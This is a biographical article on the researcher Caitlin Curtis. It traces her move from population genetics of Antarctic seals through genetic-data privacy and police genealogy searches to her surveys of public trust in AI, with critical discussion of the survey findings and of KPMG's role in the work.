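# Caitlin Curtis: from genetics to research on trust in AI and its governance

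## Education, research posts and teaching

Caitlin Curtis is a researcher at the University of Queensland (UQ) in Brisbane, Australia. She works on responsible AI, studying how companies and public bodies can use AI without harming people and what makes the public willing to rely on it. Curtis trained as a population geneticist and wrote about the privacy of DNA data before turning to AI. She wrote a series of surveys of public trust in AI with the management professor Nicole Gillespie and the researcher Steve Lockey. She has also published on how organisations and governments should make AI trustworthy.

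In this research, trust in AI means being willing to make oneself vulnerable to an AI system, by relying on its output or sharing data with it, because one expects it to work well. Someone who photographs a mole with a phone app, reads that it is harmless and skips the doctor is trusting the app, and bears the harm if it is wrong. Trustworthiness means the qualities that give people good reason to trust the app and its maker, such as a low rate of missed cancers and careful handling of the photographs. AI governance is the laws, standards and internal rules that determine how people build and use AI, and who is accountable for it. For the mole app, it would include safety rules for medical devices and liability for a missed melanoma.

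How much people trust an app can differ from how trustworthy it is, so researchers have to measure the two separately. The UQ AI Collaboratory, the university's AI initiative, describes a planned self-assessment tool that would let public-sector managers do this. Managers would look for gaps between their practices and the principles of trustworthy AI, and track how much people trust the service over time.

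### Genetics: seals, sawfish and ibis mummies

Curtis earned a PhD in biology from the University of South Florida in 2009, with a dissertation on the population genetics of Antarctic seals. Population geneticists work out a population's size and history from variation in its members' DNA.

For one part of her dissertation, Curtis developed a laboratory protocol that tells male seals from females by two genes, ZFX on the X chromosome and ZFY on the Y. She screened 368 animals from the Ross and Amundsen seas: 168 crabeater seals, 159 Weddell seals and 41 Ross seals. She compared the genetic results with the sex that collectors had recorded. The two differed in up to 6.7 per cent of cases, depending on the species. Curtis could not tell whether the mismatches came from errors in the field or in the laboratory. She also left open the possibility that both records were right and pollution had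 disturbed the animals' development.

The rest of the work estimated effective population sizes. The effective population size is the number of breeding animals in an idealised population that would lose genetic variation as fast as the real one does, rather than a headcount. For the females, Curtis used mitochondrial DNA, which passes only from mother to offspring. Variation in this DNA yields θ = 2Nμ, where N is the effective number of females and μ is the mutation rate per generation. Dividing θ by 2μ gives N, so assuming a mutation rate twice the true one halves the estimate. Curtis made a second set of estimates from microsatellites, which are short repeated stretches of DNA on the ordinary chromosomes, inherited from both parents.

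| Species | Effective number of females (mitochondrial DNA) | Effective population size (microsatellites) |
|---|---|---|
| Weddell seal | 40,700 to 63,000 | 147,850 |
| Ross seal | 44,400 to 97,800 | 344,950 |
| Crabeater seal | 358,500 to 531,900 | 939,600 |

Comparing the two columns helps show how the animals breed. When a few males father most of the pups, the estimate from both parents' DNA falls relative to the estimate from the mothers' DNA alone. In the Ross seal it was relatively high, and Curtis concluded that the species may be serially monogamous, with each animal keeping to one mate at a time. The DNA also suggested that Weddell seals had multiplied suddenly about 731,000 years ago and crabeater seals about 1.6 million years ago. Both expansions came during periods of heavier glaciation, when spreading pack ice may have given the seals more room. None of the three species showed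 signs of a recent, lasting collapse.

This work trained Curtis in laboratory genetics and in drawing statistical conclusions from limited samples. Curtis published the seal research in three journal articles between 2007 and 2011, all with Brent Stewart and Stephen Karl, who both sat on the dissertation committee. The UQ AI Collaboratory, in *Dr Caitlin Curtis*, mentions "subsequent training and experience in policy and communication" but doesn't give a place or date.

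Several studies of Florida wildlife followed. The University of Queensland's list of Curtis's works includes a 2010 report on young smalltooth sawfish in the Charlotte Harbor estuary, a 2011 paper on the genetic diversity that this critically endangered fish retained through a population collapse, and a 2016 paper on its long attachment to particular sites. In 2012 she and eleven co-authors published a paper on 59 genetic markers for studying hybrids between the native Florida mottled duck and invasive mallards. Her employer in these years is unknown, because her published biographies list none for the period directly after her doctorate and authorship of a paper is not evidence of employment.

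By the mid-2010s Curtis was working on ancient remains. An undated author page at The Conversation, a website where academics write for the general public, lists her as an honorary research fellow at both the University of Queensland (UQ) and Griffith University. It describes her as a molecular biologist who had for some years used second-generation DNA sequencing to study evolution in mummified remains and in living birds. This method reads very many short fragments at once, which suits ancient DNA because DNA breaks up with age. The birds included the sacred ibis, which the ancient Egyptians mummified. Curtis co-wrote a 2015 paper on the radiocarbon dating of ibis mummies. UQ also lists a 2018 essay on the ibis as "the first test of evolution" and a 2019 study of the mummies' mitochondrial genomes, both of which appeared after she had moved into policy research.

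### Posts at the University of Queensland

The move took her to the Centre for Policy Futures, a UQ research centre that dates its work from 2017 and advises governments, industry and community groups on how well current policies will work under future conditions. Its researchers publish independent studies and write commissioned reports and policy briefs. The Centre's *Capability statement* includes AI, commercial DNA testing and genomics in healthcare, which are close to Curtis's own subjects.

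Curtis was working there by June 2018, when the University of Queensland announced in *Two out of five ain't bad* (2018) that she had won a place in the Top 5 science programme, run by UNSW and the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster. The prize was a two-week residency in July with the ABC's science journalists. UNSW's *Top 5 young science communicators launch into media residencies* (2018) reports more than 150 applicants for the five places. Curtis said she wanted to learn to communicate science "in a way that really reaches people".

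Curtis received a Tall Poppy Science Award, which recognises both research and science communication, in 2019. The Australian Institute of Policy and Science, in *Dr Caitlin Curtis*, described her then as lead research fellow on UQ's Genomics in Society initiative, a group studying the consequences of wider genetic testing. She still did some work in genetics, co-supervising doctoral students on the genomes of two disease-carrying mosquito species and developing a platform for sharing genomic data securely.

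She later added a post at the UQ Business School. An older staff list, the Centre for Policy Futures' *Our people*, gives her Business School title as "Research Fellow (Trust) & Lecturer", alongside her fellowship at the Centre. UQ Cyber's page *Dr Caitlin Curtis* also lists an affiliate research fellowship at the School of Public Health. Neither page gives starting dates for these posts.

Her position at the end of 2026 is less clear. The latest copy of her University of Queensland staff profile, *Dr Caitlin Curtis*, describes her research and lists her as available to supervise students, but gives no job title. Earlier in 2026, the Centre for Policy Futures listed her among its academics as a research fellow and Business School lecturer. A later list from the Centre omits her without explanation, but this does not show that she has left the university. The journal article *How to Demonstrate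 Trustworthy Use of AI in Public Services* (Smith, Gillespie and colleagues, 2026) gives her affiliations as the Business School and the Centre, and the university described her as an "internationally recognised responsible AI researcher" when advertising a public panel on 1 October 2026.

During these years, Curtis was also an investigator on a project outside AI, an Indigenous-led study of how First Nations people experience discrimination when they seek health care. Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council funded it with a grant of about A$1.28 million, according to GrantConnect's *Grant Award View* (2020). That government record dates the grant from January 2021 to December 2023, while the university's dates are 2021 to 2024. The researchers also set out to develop, with Indigenous Australians, an interpretation of the right to health services in Queensland's Human Rights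 Act 2019, according to the Centre for Policy Futures' *Advancing equitable and non-discriminatory access to health services for First Nations peoples*. Another aim, closer to Curtis's training, was to learn what Indigenous people and health workers thought genomic medicine might mean for patients' families.

### Teaching responsible AI

At the Business School, Curtis led the creation and teaching of the course Responsible AI, according to *Dr Caitlin Curtis*, a profile from the Australia and New Zealand School of Government (ANZSOG). The course is part of the Master of Business Analytics, and UQ calls it one of the first of its kind in Australia.

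The 2025 outline for the University of Queensland course *Responsible AI (BSAN7210)* does not name that year's teacher. Students learn to examine the ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) of an AI system, spending a week on each before applying all three to cases. In one fictional case, a high school mines student data to reduce dropouts, which raises questions of privacy and consent. "Hiring by Machine" is about fairness in recruitment, and another case is about whether people should know that they are dealing with an AI system. For the first assignment, worth 45 per cent of the mark, students choose a real AI technology and write a short essay on each of the three areas. The rest of the mark comes from a group presentation and an individual reflection with recommendations for a particular audience. Students may not use generative AI for either assignment.

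Curtis had used the same three headings in her work on genomics. In 2019 she belonged to an ELSI group within the Queensland Genomics Health Alliance and was first author of a report on the ethical, legal and social implications of genomics for the state's health system. The method suits both subjects because it helps students see problems they would miss if they checked only for accuracy. A DNA test or an algorithm can be accurate and lawful and still do damage once thousands of people depend on it.

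Curtis also coordinates and moderates "Ask Me Anything about AI", a series in which audiences put questions to panels of technical researchers and people from fields such as communication, law and policy. The UQ AI Collaboratory's *Ask Me Anything about what we can predict from social media* featured the computer scientist Xue Li, who had written with Curtis on sharing genomic data privately, and Nicholas Carah, who studies advertising on digital platforms. According to the UQ AI Collaboratory, Curtis hosted another session on chatbots and social bots, with a specialist in information retrieval and a social media researcher.

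In July 2025 Curtis made the case for such teaching to a wider public in *AI is now part of our world*, an article for The Conversation that Stuff republished. She wrote it with Rachel Fitzgerald, an associate professor and deputy associate dean in UQ's Faculty of Business, Economics and Law. They argued that every student should graduate with a basic understanding of AI, its limits, the role of human judgement and what responsible use looks like in their field. They wrote that most Australian students get no formal teaching in this unless they are studying computing or certain other science and technology degrees. A growing number of universities let students use AI in certain assessments if they acknowledge it, but this does not teach them how the tools work.

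Fitzgerald and Curtis based their case on risks in the professions. A lawyer who relies too heavily on AI may file a flawed court document, and a careless teacher may pass on a biased or false version of history. A business graduate may use a hiring tool that favours candidates by race or gender. Fitzgerald and Curtis wanted graduates to spot such problems before they do harm and to notice their own biases, which affect the questions people ask an AI system and how they interpret the answers. They proposed that teams from technology, law, ethics and the social sciences teach the content through core modules or even mandatory training. Government would help with grants, national policy and shared teaching materials.

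The argument is plausible but thinly supported. The professional examples are hypothetical, and the authors gave no count of existing courses and no evidence that such teaching changes how graduates behave at work. They cited AI ethics programmes at the University of Texas at Austin and the University of Edinburgh, but noted that both are aimed at graduate students. Curtis's own course is also open only to students in the business analytics master's degree, so it does not reach the undergraduates in law, teaching or health whom the authors had in mind.

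## Genetic data, police access and the move to AI

In December 2017 Curtis and James Hereward, a biologist at UQ, published an article on who can see people's digital genomic data. They wrote several more over the next year, as police began searching family-history websites for suspects. Curtis was first author of the scholarly version of their case, "Protecting trust in medical genetics in the new era of forensics", published in *Genetics in Medicine* in December 2018. Her co-authors were Hereward, the genomics researcher Marie Mangelsdorf, the law professor John Devereux and Karen Hussey, who directed the Centre for Policy Futures. They called for an Australian Genetic Data Protection Act. The same five people made the argument to general readers that week in *Dramatic advances in forensics expose the need for genetic data legislation* (Curtis, Hereward and colleagues, 2018).

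### How police use the new methods

Genetic genealogy means finding a person through relatives whose DNA is in a family-history database. Police databases were poorly suited to this. CODIS, the American one, held about 17.7 million profiles in 2018, mostly from convicted offenders, and could reveal only close family. Police had been looking at around 20 DNA markers per person, according to *'Get a warrant'*, an iTnews report on the 2018 article. An ancestry test reads about 700,000, enough to identify third cousins, who share great-great-grandparents.

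The method became famous through the Golden State Killer case, which covered 12 murders and at least 45 rapes in California between 1976 and 1986. *Should police have access to genetic genealogy databases?* (Guerrini, Robinson and colleagues, 2018) describes how investigators solved it. They made a genetic profile from crime-scene DNA and uploaded it under a false name to GEDmatch, a free website run by hobbyists, where customers of testing companies compare their results. The site found a partial match with at least one distant relative. Investigators then built family trees, searched them for suspects and settled on Joseph James DeAngelo, a former police officer. They followed him and matched DNA from an object he had thrown away to the crime-scene DNA. Police arrested him on 24 April 2018.

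DNA phenotyping means predicting traits such as appearance or ancestry from a DNA sample. According to the US National Academies' *Forensic DNA Phenotyping* (2024), it is meant to give investigators leads on an unidentified person. The geneticist and science writer Ricki Lewis, in the Genetic Literacy Project's *Why a proposed DNA data protection plan is a great idea* (2019), gives the example of a headless corpse, where variants in the genes OCA2 and HERC2 could suggest that the victim had blue eyes. Predicting a whole face is much harder. The American company Parabon was selling police facial predictions and genealogy searches, although several prominent scientists doubted that the predicted faces were reliable. Curtis and her co-authors asked how anyone could trust the accuracy of such algorithms when outsiders could not read the code or check the results.

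### The argument for a new law

Curtis and colleagues thought that police and medical uses of DNA were converging. Forensic profiles and ancestry tests record different kinds of genetic data, which used to keep the databases separate. By 2018, the researchers explained, new statistical methods could link a forensic profile to a close relative's ancestry data, and could also identify anonymous participants in medical research. Phenotyping brought the two fields closer still, because police might now be able to predict disease or mental health from a crime scene sample. In a 2018 University of Queensland news release, Curtis said people might accept a health risk score from a doctor, but asked whether they wanted police to predict a suspect's mental health or courts to consider the result. It was also unclear whether police who found a high risk of disease would have to tell the suspect.

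A person who shares their DNA also exposes relatives who never agreed to it. Curtis's undated slides, *Genetic data*, give the average number of relatives in a person's own generation: 2.5 siblings, 7.5 first cousins, 38 second cousins and 190 third cousins, or 238 people in all. Because people have so many relatives, a fairly small database can reach most of a population. The authors wrote that uploads from as little as 2 per cent of people might be enough to identify everyone. As a rough calculation, if each of 190 third cousins independently had a 2 per cent chance of being in the database, the chance that none of them was there would be 0.98 to the power of 190, or about 2 per cent, so about 98 per cent of people would have at least one third cousin in it. Real uploads are less evenly spread, since relatives often take up family history together, and police still have to turn a match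 into a name.

Estimates of how many people police could already trace varied. In 2018 the authors cited an estimate that more than 90 per cent of Americans of European descent had a third cousin or closer relative on GEDmatch. Five years later Curtis wrote that such searches could trace 60 per cent of that group, a figure from a 2018 paper by Yaniv Erlich and colleagues. Most people in the group had never uploaded anything.

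A leak of genetic data is also permanent, because nobody can replace their genome as they would a stolen credit card. Unlike a credit card number, a genome contains information about a person's relatives and future health. Scientists can't yet interpret some of this information, so people who agree to share their data today can't know everything they are giving away.

The authors' main conclusion from these points was that patients who need a doctor to sequence their genome may refuse if they believe the result could end up with the police. Their treatment may then suffer.

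The proposed Act would set out how, when and why anyone could access genetic data, and would make people the owners of their own data. Under the law as the authors described it, the laboratory that produced the data owned the record. Unlike ordinary property rights, the new ownership could not be sold or given away, so a customer could not lose control by clicking through a testing company's terms. The authors wanted clear limits on the use of medical data, by police or anyone else, so that it did not become a forensic resource. They added that education and new technology would have to support the law.

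Ownership would protect relatives less than it would protect the person tested. A man who owns his data still exposes his third cousins if he chooses to publish it. Protecting them depends on the other half of the proposal, the rules on access. In their public account, the authors say little about these rules and do not specify which crimes would justify a search or who would approve one.

### What police gain, and whether patients would stay away

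Genetic genealogy has solved crimes that other methods had not. *Bridging Disciplines to Form a New One*, a 2022 review, estimates that it had helped in more than 500 cases, mostly in the United States, though nobody has an exact count because police do not have to report its use. *Beyond STRs*, a 2026 review, gives a similar figure of several hundred American investigations. Police also use the method to identify human remains, which helps families who are not suspected of any crime.

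In May 2018, weeks after DeAngelo's arrest, Guerrini and colleagues surveyed 1,587 American adults online. Of these, 79 per cent supported police searches of websites that identify relatives, and 62 per cent would let testing companies disclose customer information to police. Average support across police activities was 80 per cent for finding violent offenders and 39 per cent for finding non-violent ones. The researchers called the results preliminary, and the sample was not typical of the country. Respondents were young, 59 per cent said that they or a family member had been a victim of crime, and 24 per cent had worked in law enforcement or had a relative who had.

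In *A World of Difference*, a study in the *Duke Law Journal*, lay people rated police access to genetic data as at least as intrusive as a search of their bedroom, text messages or emails, according to slides published by the National Academies. It made no difference whether a health provider, a testing company or a public genealogy site held the data. The two findings are compatible, since people can regard a search as a serious intrusion and still want police to carry it out in a murder case.

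Neither finding shows whether police access keeps patients away from genetic tests, the claim on which the 2018 argument depends. People's opinions about a police search for a killer may not predict whether they would take a test. The authors' article for general readers gives no figures on patients who refused. It cites public concern about My Health Record, Australia's digital health record system, as a sign that people care who sees their medical information. That inference is reasonable, but the authors needed evidence that patients act on this concern by refusing tests.

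The cases also give only indirect support to the prediction that patients will stay away. Police found DeAngelo through a website where hobbyists had posted their own results, and no hospital opened its files. Patients would stay away only if they thought police would search medical records next, or if they didn't distinguish between the two kinds of database. The *Duke Law Journal* result makes the second possibility more plausible, because respondents objected about equally to searches of each kind. But the harm is still a prediction, and a study of people whose doctors had offered them a test would be a much better way to check it.

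In response to the case for police access, the authors argued that their proposed law would not stop police catching offenders. Curtis said it would define uses that were ethical and had community support. Some later American laws also allow police access within limits. The Regulatory Review's *Navigating Genetic Data Privacy and Law Enforcement Access* (2024) reports that Maryland and Montana were the first states to limit police use of genealogy, and that Montana requires a search warrant for consumer DNA databases unless users have waived their right to privacy. GEDmatch also changed its policy in 2018 to explicitly allow police searches in cases of homicide and sexual assault. Such limits would probably prevent police from solving some cases, but the authors did not estimate how many.

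Some reasons for limits do not depend on patients' behaviour. Earlier in the Golden State Killer investigation, a match on another genealogy site led police to an elderly man in an Oregon nursing home, whom they later cleared. Guerrini and colleagues argued that mistakes like this can harm innocent people, and that relatives who do not know their DNA is searchable cannot have accepted the risk. These are firmer grounds for a law than the effect on medicine, because the harm has already happened.

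Lewis supported the idea of an Act but thought it was too late. As the Genetic Literacy Project article points out, owning data means little once people have put it on Ancestry or GEDmatch, and anyone can look for their relatives on Facebook. Lewis was right that a law cannot retrieve copies already in circulation, but it could still control what police do with them. It could also protect medical genomes that laboratories have yet to sequence, which were the authors' main concern.

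### A second attempt through the Privacy Act

Australia still had no such Act in March 2023, when Curtis took the proposal to the federal government's review of its general privacy law. In *Submission to the Review of the Privacy Act 1988 (Cth)*, Curtis, Hereward and Newton (2023) supported the review's proposal to list both genetic and genomic data as sensitive information. They also wanted the Privacy Act to recognise such data as the most sensitive category, and as a special type that needs its own protection and regulation. The third author, Giselle Newton, worked on digital cultures at UQ.

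Their main concern had shifted somewhat since the 2018 article, from trust in medicine to human rights. They argued that genetic data is extremely hard to anonymise, and that it can predict behaviour and future health, which raises the risk of discrimination, particularly for children. They also argued that it affects relatives across generations, including people not yet born. Because families share DNA, they wrote, society has to settle privacy questions that individuals cannot settle alone. This corrects a weakness in the 2018 proposal, which emphasised individual ownership.

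Curtis and colleagues also pointed out that governments had not acted on many of the 144 recommendations on protecting genetic information that the Australian Law Reform Commission and a national ethics committee made in 2003. The submission repeated the call for a Genetic Data Protection Act, but neither of its two formal recommendations set a rule for police access.

### From genomic data to AI

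By then Curtis had been publishing on AI for several years. An early connection to the subject was the Human Rights and Technology Project, a national consultation run by the Australian Human Rights Commission. The Commission's *Issues Paper* (2018) named facial recognition and AI among the technologies that pose new challenges. Curtis, Mangelsdorf and Hereward made a submission that year, and Curtis made another in 2020 with Hereward and Amelia Radke. In the 2020 round, the Commission proposed a national strategy on new technologies with funded leadership on AI, according to its *Human Rights and Technology Project Discussion Paper Submission Form* (2020). It is unclear from their titles how much either submission dealt with AI.

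Her colleagues at the Centre for Policy Futures were also connecting the two fields. The Centre's March 2019 *Submission to Australian Human Rights Commission and World Economic Forum* recommended that a proposed national body for responsible innovation oversee genetic technologies as well as AI, because digital tools and big data were becoming part of genetics. This was the Centre's position and is not evidence of Curtis's own reasons for moving to AI.

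Curtis also worked with computer scientists on technical ways to protect data. The University of Queensland lists a 2019 conference paper on sharing genomic data privately for genome-wide association studies, with Yanjun Zhang as first author and Curtis as fifth of six. These studies compare the DNA of many people to find variants that are more common in those with a particular disease. They need large samples, but hospitals may be unable or unwilling to send patients' genomes to a central database.

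A second paper, *PrivColl* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2020), generalised the aim to machine learning, presenting a way for several organisations to train one model without showing each other their data. Its example is a group of online shops that hold different ratings of the same products and would make better recommendations together. Curtis was the fourth of six authors, but authorship alone does not show which part of the work she did.

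The central technique is additive secret sharing, which lets people learn a total without learning the individual numbers. For example, three shops might hold the numbers 12, 7 and 20. Each shop splits its number into three random-looking shares that add up to it, counting only the last two digits of any sum. It keeps one share and sends one to each of the other shops.

| | Share for shop A | Share for shop B | Share for shop C | Last two digits of the sum |
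|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop A's number | 45 | 81 | 86 | 12 |
| Shop B's number | 30 | 52 | 25 | 07 |
| Shop C's number | 64 | 9 | 47 | 20 |
| Total each shop reports | 39 | 42 | 58 | 39 |

Each shop adds up the shares in its column and reports only that total to a central computer. The three totals sum to 39, which is 12 + 7 + 20, yet no shop has seen another's number. PrivColl works the same way with much larger numbers.

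In training, each organisation multiplies its data by its part of the model to get the secret number. The central computer obtains the combined prediction, works out how the model should change to reduce the error, and sends that correction back. Each organisation then updates its part, and the process repeats. The final model is the same as one trained on pooled data. Earlier methods added noise, which made models less accurate, or used heavier encryption, which made training slow. On a standard set of images of handwritten digits, PrivColl took about 22.5 minutes to process every sample with a small neural network, compared with more than 81 hours for an earlier system called SecureML.

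The guarantee depends on participants following the procedure, although Zhang and colleagues allowed for the possibility that they might snoop. It also requires at least two organisations to stay out of any collusion, because if all but one colluded, they could subtract their own numbers from the total to find the remaining organisation's number. A method like this also does not limit what an organisation may do with data it already holds, so it would complement a law on access without replacing it.

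Curtis's subject changed most clearly in 2020, when she published her first survey of trust in AI with Lockey and Gillespie. The three also responded to an earlier stage of the Privacy Act review that year. Their *Submission to the Review of the Privacy Act 1988 (Cth)* (Curtis, Lockey and Gillespie, 2020) addressed whether the Act protected personal information effectively and gave organisations a practical framework for good privacy practice.

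Curtis's university profile gives no reason for the move, and she continued to work on genetic data. The University of Queensland lists a December 2021 article she wrote with Hereward on the arrival of DNA phenotyping in Australian policing, published in the same year as her second survey on AI. The 2023 submission on genetic data came a month after a much larger AI survey.

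## Surveys of public trust in AI with Nicole Gillespie and Steve Lockey

Nicole Gillespie, who led the survey research, is an organisational psychologist who studies how organisations gain trust and repair it after losing it. She joined the UQ Business School in January 2010, according to the University of Queensland's *Professor Nicole Gillespie*, and later held its KPMG Chair in Organisational Trust. KPMG, which audits companies and advises businesses and governments, created the chair with the university through a partnership they formalised in 2019, according to UQ Business School's *Trust issues* (2021). When the school announced the post, its dean, Julie Cogin, said recent royal commissions had shown how widely Australian organisations were breaching trust.

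Steve Lockey was a researcher at the same school. In *A Review of Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Lockey, Gillespie and two colleagues described the research as fragmented and said that researchers knew little about what different groups risk when they depend on AI. Curtis did not co-write the review, but she joined Lockey and Gillespie for the surveys.

The three began with a national survey of Australians, published as *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lockey, Gillespie and Curtis, 2020). A month later, *Achieving Trustworthy AI* (Gillespie, Curtis and colleagues, 2020) offered organisations a model to follow. A five-country study came out in 2021 and a 17-country study in February 2023. Javad Pool, also of the Business School, and Ali Akbari of KPMG joined them for the 17-country study.

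| Report | Authors, in order | Respondents | When they answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian survey (October 2020) | Lockey, Gillespie, Curtis | 2,575 | 24 June to 21 July 2020 |
| Trustworthy AI model (November 2020) | Gillespie, Curtis, Bianchi, Akbari, Fentener van Vlissingen | No survey | Not applicable |
| Five-country study (2021) | Gillespie, Lockey, Curtis | More than 6,000 in Australia, Canada, Germany, the UK and the US | 2020 |
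| 17-country study (2023) | Gillespie, Lockey, Curtis, Pool, Akbari | 17,193 | September and October 2022 |

Curtis was also first author of the article that presented the Australian results to general readers in The Conversation on 29 October 2020. Respondents gave all the survey answers in the table before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so few of them would have talked with an AI system like it.

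### The Australian survey and the trustworthy AI model

Lockey and colleagues drew their sample from a research panel, a pool of people who have agreed to take surveys, and matched it to the Australian population by gender, age and state. They also checked how many respondents had downloaded COVIDSafe, the government's contact-tracing app. The share was within one percentage point of the figure in a separate survey by the Australian National University. This check was useful because respondents who were unusually relaxed about sharing data would have made trust look higher than it was.

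The researchers measured trust with eight questions. Respondents rated how willing they were to rely on information from an AI system and to share information with it. The seven-point scale ran from "completely unwilling" to "completely willing", with "neither willing nor unwilling" in the middle. For AI in general, 39 per cent were unwilling, 30 per cent neutral and 31 per cent willing. When asked about a particular use, such as policing, healthcare, hiring or financial investment, 46 per cent were unwilling. People were slightly more reluctant to share information with a system (45 per cent) than to rely on information from it (40 per cent).

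Australians tended to doubt the motives behind AI more than its accuracy. In their report on the trustworthy AI model, Gillespie and colleagues wrote that 56 per cent agreed that AI systems produce reliable output, but 67 per cent were unconvinced that the systems operate with integrity and humanity. About three quarters thought companies developed AI for financial gain rather than to benefit society. Only 24 per cent had high confidence in companies to develop and use AI, compared with 51 to 55 per cent for universities, research institutions and defence organisations. Ninety-six per cent expected regulation, and 45 per cent disagreed that existing laws were enough to make AI safe.

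Many respondents did not know when they were using AI. Of the 78 per cent who used social media, 59 per cent were unaware that it involves AI, or 46 per cent of the whole sample. Some of them may have told the researchers that they would not rely on AI and then opened an app that used it to choose what they read. The survey therefore measures how people feel about something called AI better than it measures what they do.

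The trustworthy AI model was advice for the organisations that people doubted. Gillespie, Curtis and three KPMG co-authors interviewed 18 people, several of them at KPMG, and grouped their recommendations under six headings: organisational alignment, data, algorithms, security, legal and ethics. One safeguard under ethics is that anyone affected by an AI decision should be able to challenge it through a fair human review. As an example of what can go wrong, they cited "robodebt", the Australian government's automated system for calculating and recovering welfare overpayments, whose errors harmed citizens and led to a class action. They wanted departments to work on the safeguards together, because an accurate algorithm can still do harm if nobody in the organisation is accountable for its results.

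### Seventeen countries before ChatGPT

For the 17-country study, the researchers randomly assigned each respondent one of five AI uses, including healthcare, human resources and AI in general, and asked about trust in that use. Because random assignment makes the five groups alike on average, higher trust in one group is probably due to the use itself. An even split would give about 1,010 people per country and 200 per use within each country. A percentage based on 200 answers has a margin of error of about seven points, so comparisons between uses are much more precise across all 17 countries than within one.

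Overall, 39 per cent were willing to trust AI, 32 per cent were ambivalent and 29 per cent were unwilling. People trusted AI more in healthcare than in human resources, according to the University of Queensland's *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study. They had more faith in its capability than in its safety, security and fairness, much as the Australians had in 2020. While 85 per cent expected AI to bring benefits, only half thought these outweighed the risks. Cyber security was the most common worry.

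People in Brazil, China, India and South Africa were more trusting than people in Western countries. *Trust in AI* (Lockey and Gillespie, 2025), which uses the same 17,193 responses, reports that people in all the countries shared concerns about the risks. Much of the difference seems to come from how people weigh those risks against the benefits. *A survey of over 17,000 people*, an article in The Conversation by Gillespie, Curtis and colleagues, reports that a large majority in the emerging economies thought the benefits outweighed the risks, compared with a minority in Western countries. Part of the gap could also come from the samples. The surveys were online, so they are likely to have missed poorer and rural people in countries where many are offline, and the study found that university-educated people were more trusting.

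Opinion on regulation was less divided. Across the 17 countries, 71 per cent of respondents thought AI regulation was necessary, with majorities in every country except India. Only 39 per cent thought current governance, regulations and laws were sufficient. On average, 97 per cent rated each of the principles of trustworthy AI, such as privacy and human oversight, as important to their trust. These ratings reveal little about priorities, because people can endorse every principle without giving anything up. Asking them to choose between, say, a more accurate system and a more transparent one would give an organisation a better idea of where to spend its money.

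When offered several ways of dividing managers' decisions between people and AI, respondents most often favoured giving humans 75 or 50 per cent of the say, and they preferred either arrangement to leaving AI out. Only 29 per cent expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminates, and 77 per cent were concerned about job losses. Managers worried less than other employees, which Gillespie and colleagues thought could cause tension, since managers usually decide whether to bring AI into a workplace.

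Five of the countries had also taken part in 2020, so the researchers could compare the results. In those countries, willingness to trust AI in general rose from 28 to 36 per cent. Only about a fifth of the 2022 respondents there, or around 1,000 people, answered about AI in general, but an eight-point rise is still too large to attribute to chance. Awareness of AI also grew in each country. Overall, people's views on whether laws and safeguards were adequate did not change, and neither did their confidence in the organisations that develop and govern AI.

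### What predicts trust

The researchers built a statistical model to find out why some people trust AI more than others, using four groups of predictors that they called pathways. The model estimates how strongly each pathway is linked with trust when the other three are held constant.

| Pathway | What it covers | Link with trust |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional | Belief that laws and safeguards make AI safe, and confidence in governments and companies to develop, use and govern it | 0.50 |
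| Motivational | Expected benefits of AI | 0.37 |
| Uncertainty reduction | Concern about the risks | −0.14 |
| Knowledge | Understanding of AI and skill with digital technology | 0.12 |

If these numbers are standardised coefficients, they can be compared directly. Among people with the same knowledge of AI and the same views on its benefits and risks, the model predicts that someone whose confidence in institutions is one standard deviation above average will have trust half a standard deviation higher than someone with average confidence. If trust follows a bell curve, that would take a person from the middle of the population to above about 69 per cent of it. The same increase in knowledge would take them only to about 55 per cent. The minus sign for risk means that more worried people trust AI less.

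The weak result for knowledge fits poorly with Gillespie's 2021 comments on the five-country study, in which she called understanding AI "a key driver of trust" and recommended that organisations educate their customers and staff. The later model gives little reason to expect that education would increase trust much, though it may be worthwhile for other reasons, such as helping people notice errors.

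Lockey and colleagues found in 2020 that belief in the adequacy of current laws was the strongest predictor of trust among Australians. They said this showed the importance of developing laws that people believe protect them. That is a reasonable policy, but the survey can't establish that such laws would raise trust. Everyone answered the questions about institutions and trust in a single sitting, so the model shows which attitudes go together but not which came first. Someone who already likes AI may assume that existing laws regulate it adequately. A generally trusting person may give high ratings to governments, companies and AI without any of these opinions causing the others.

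The comparison over time is another reason for caution. Trust rose by eight points between 2020 and 2022 while people's views of safeguards, the most heavily weighted part of the model, stayed flat. Trust can therefore grow without people feeling better protected. This does not refute the model, which explains differences between people at one moment, and trust could have risen because people saw more benefits or became used to the technology. An experiment would test the institutional pathway better. Researchers could describe the same AI system to two randomly chosen groups, tell only one that an independent body had reviewed it, and compare how willing each group was to use it.

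Such an experiment would still measure only trust. A law that reassured the public but was badly enforced might raise trust in untrustworthy systems.

### Do 72 per cent of people distrust AI?

The best-known figure from the five-country study is probably misleading. In June 2021 the University of Queensland announced in *Australians lack trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that 72 per cent of people "don't trust" AI. Trade media such as ProcessOnline, in *Australians lack trust in artificial intelligence* (2021), repeated the figure within days, and the Business School used it again that October. It counts everyone except the 28 per cent who were willing to trust AI, so it includes people who gave a neutral answer. The same method would give 69 per cent for the Australian survey, although only 39 per cent of those respondents were unwilling to trust AI.

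The headline's "don't trust" is literally correct if trust is a willingness, as the researchers define it, because a neutral person has not expressed one. A hospital that needs patients to accept an AI diagnosis can't count on the undecided. But most readers will take the phrase to mean suspicion, and the university encouraged that reading in its announcement by also describing Australians as "especially mistrusting" and discussing the causes of "distrust". A neutral answer may mean that the person's trust depends on the use. Someone who would follow an AI system's driving directions but refuse to let one judge a job application has good reason to choose the middle of the scale when asked about AI in general. The university's summary of the 2023 study was more careful, describing 61 per cent as "either ambivalent or unwilling".

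### KPMG's part in the research

KPMG has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells audit, assurance and risk consulting, so it could gain business if companies decide they need outside checks on their AI. It also wants companies to adopt the technology. James Mabbott, the partner in charge of KPMG Futures, called trust "the flywheel around which adoption and uptake will accelerate". Five KPMG staff advised on the Australian survey, and Gillespie's team worked with the firm on toolkits for organisations.

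The university responds that its own team led the design, conduct, analysis and reporting of the 2023 study. The work also had funding from outside KPMG, as an Australian Government grant to the UQ AI Collaboratory supported it alongside the grant for Gillespie's chair. The results also reflect poorly on business, as few Australians had confidence in companies to develop AI or believed that they used it for society's benefit.

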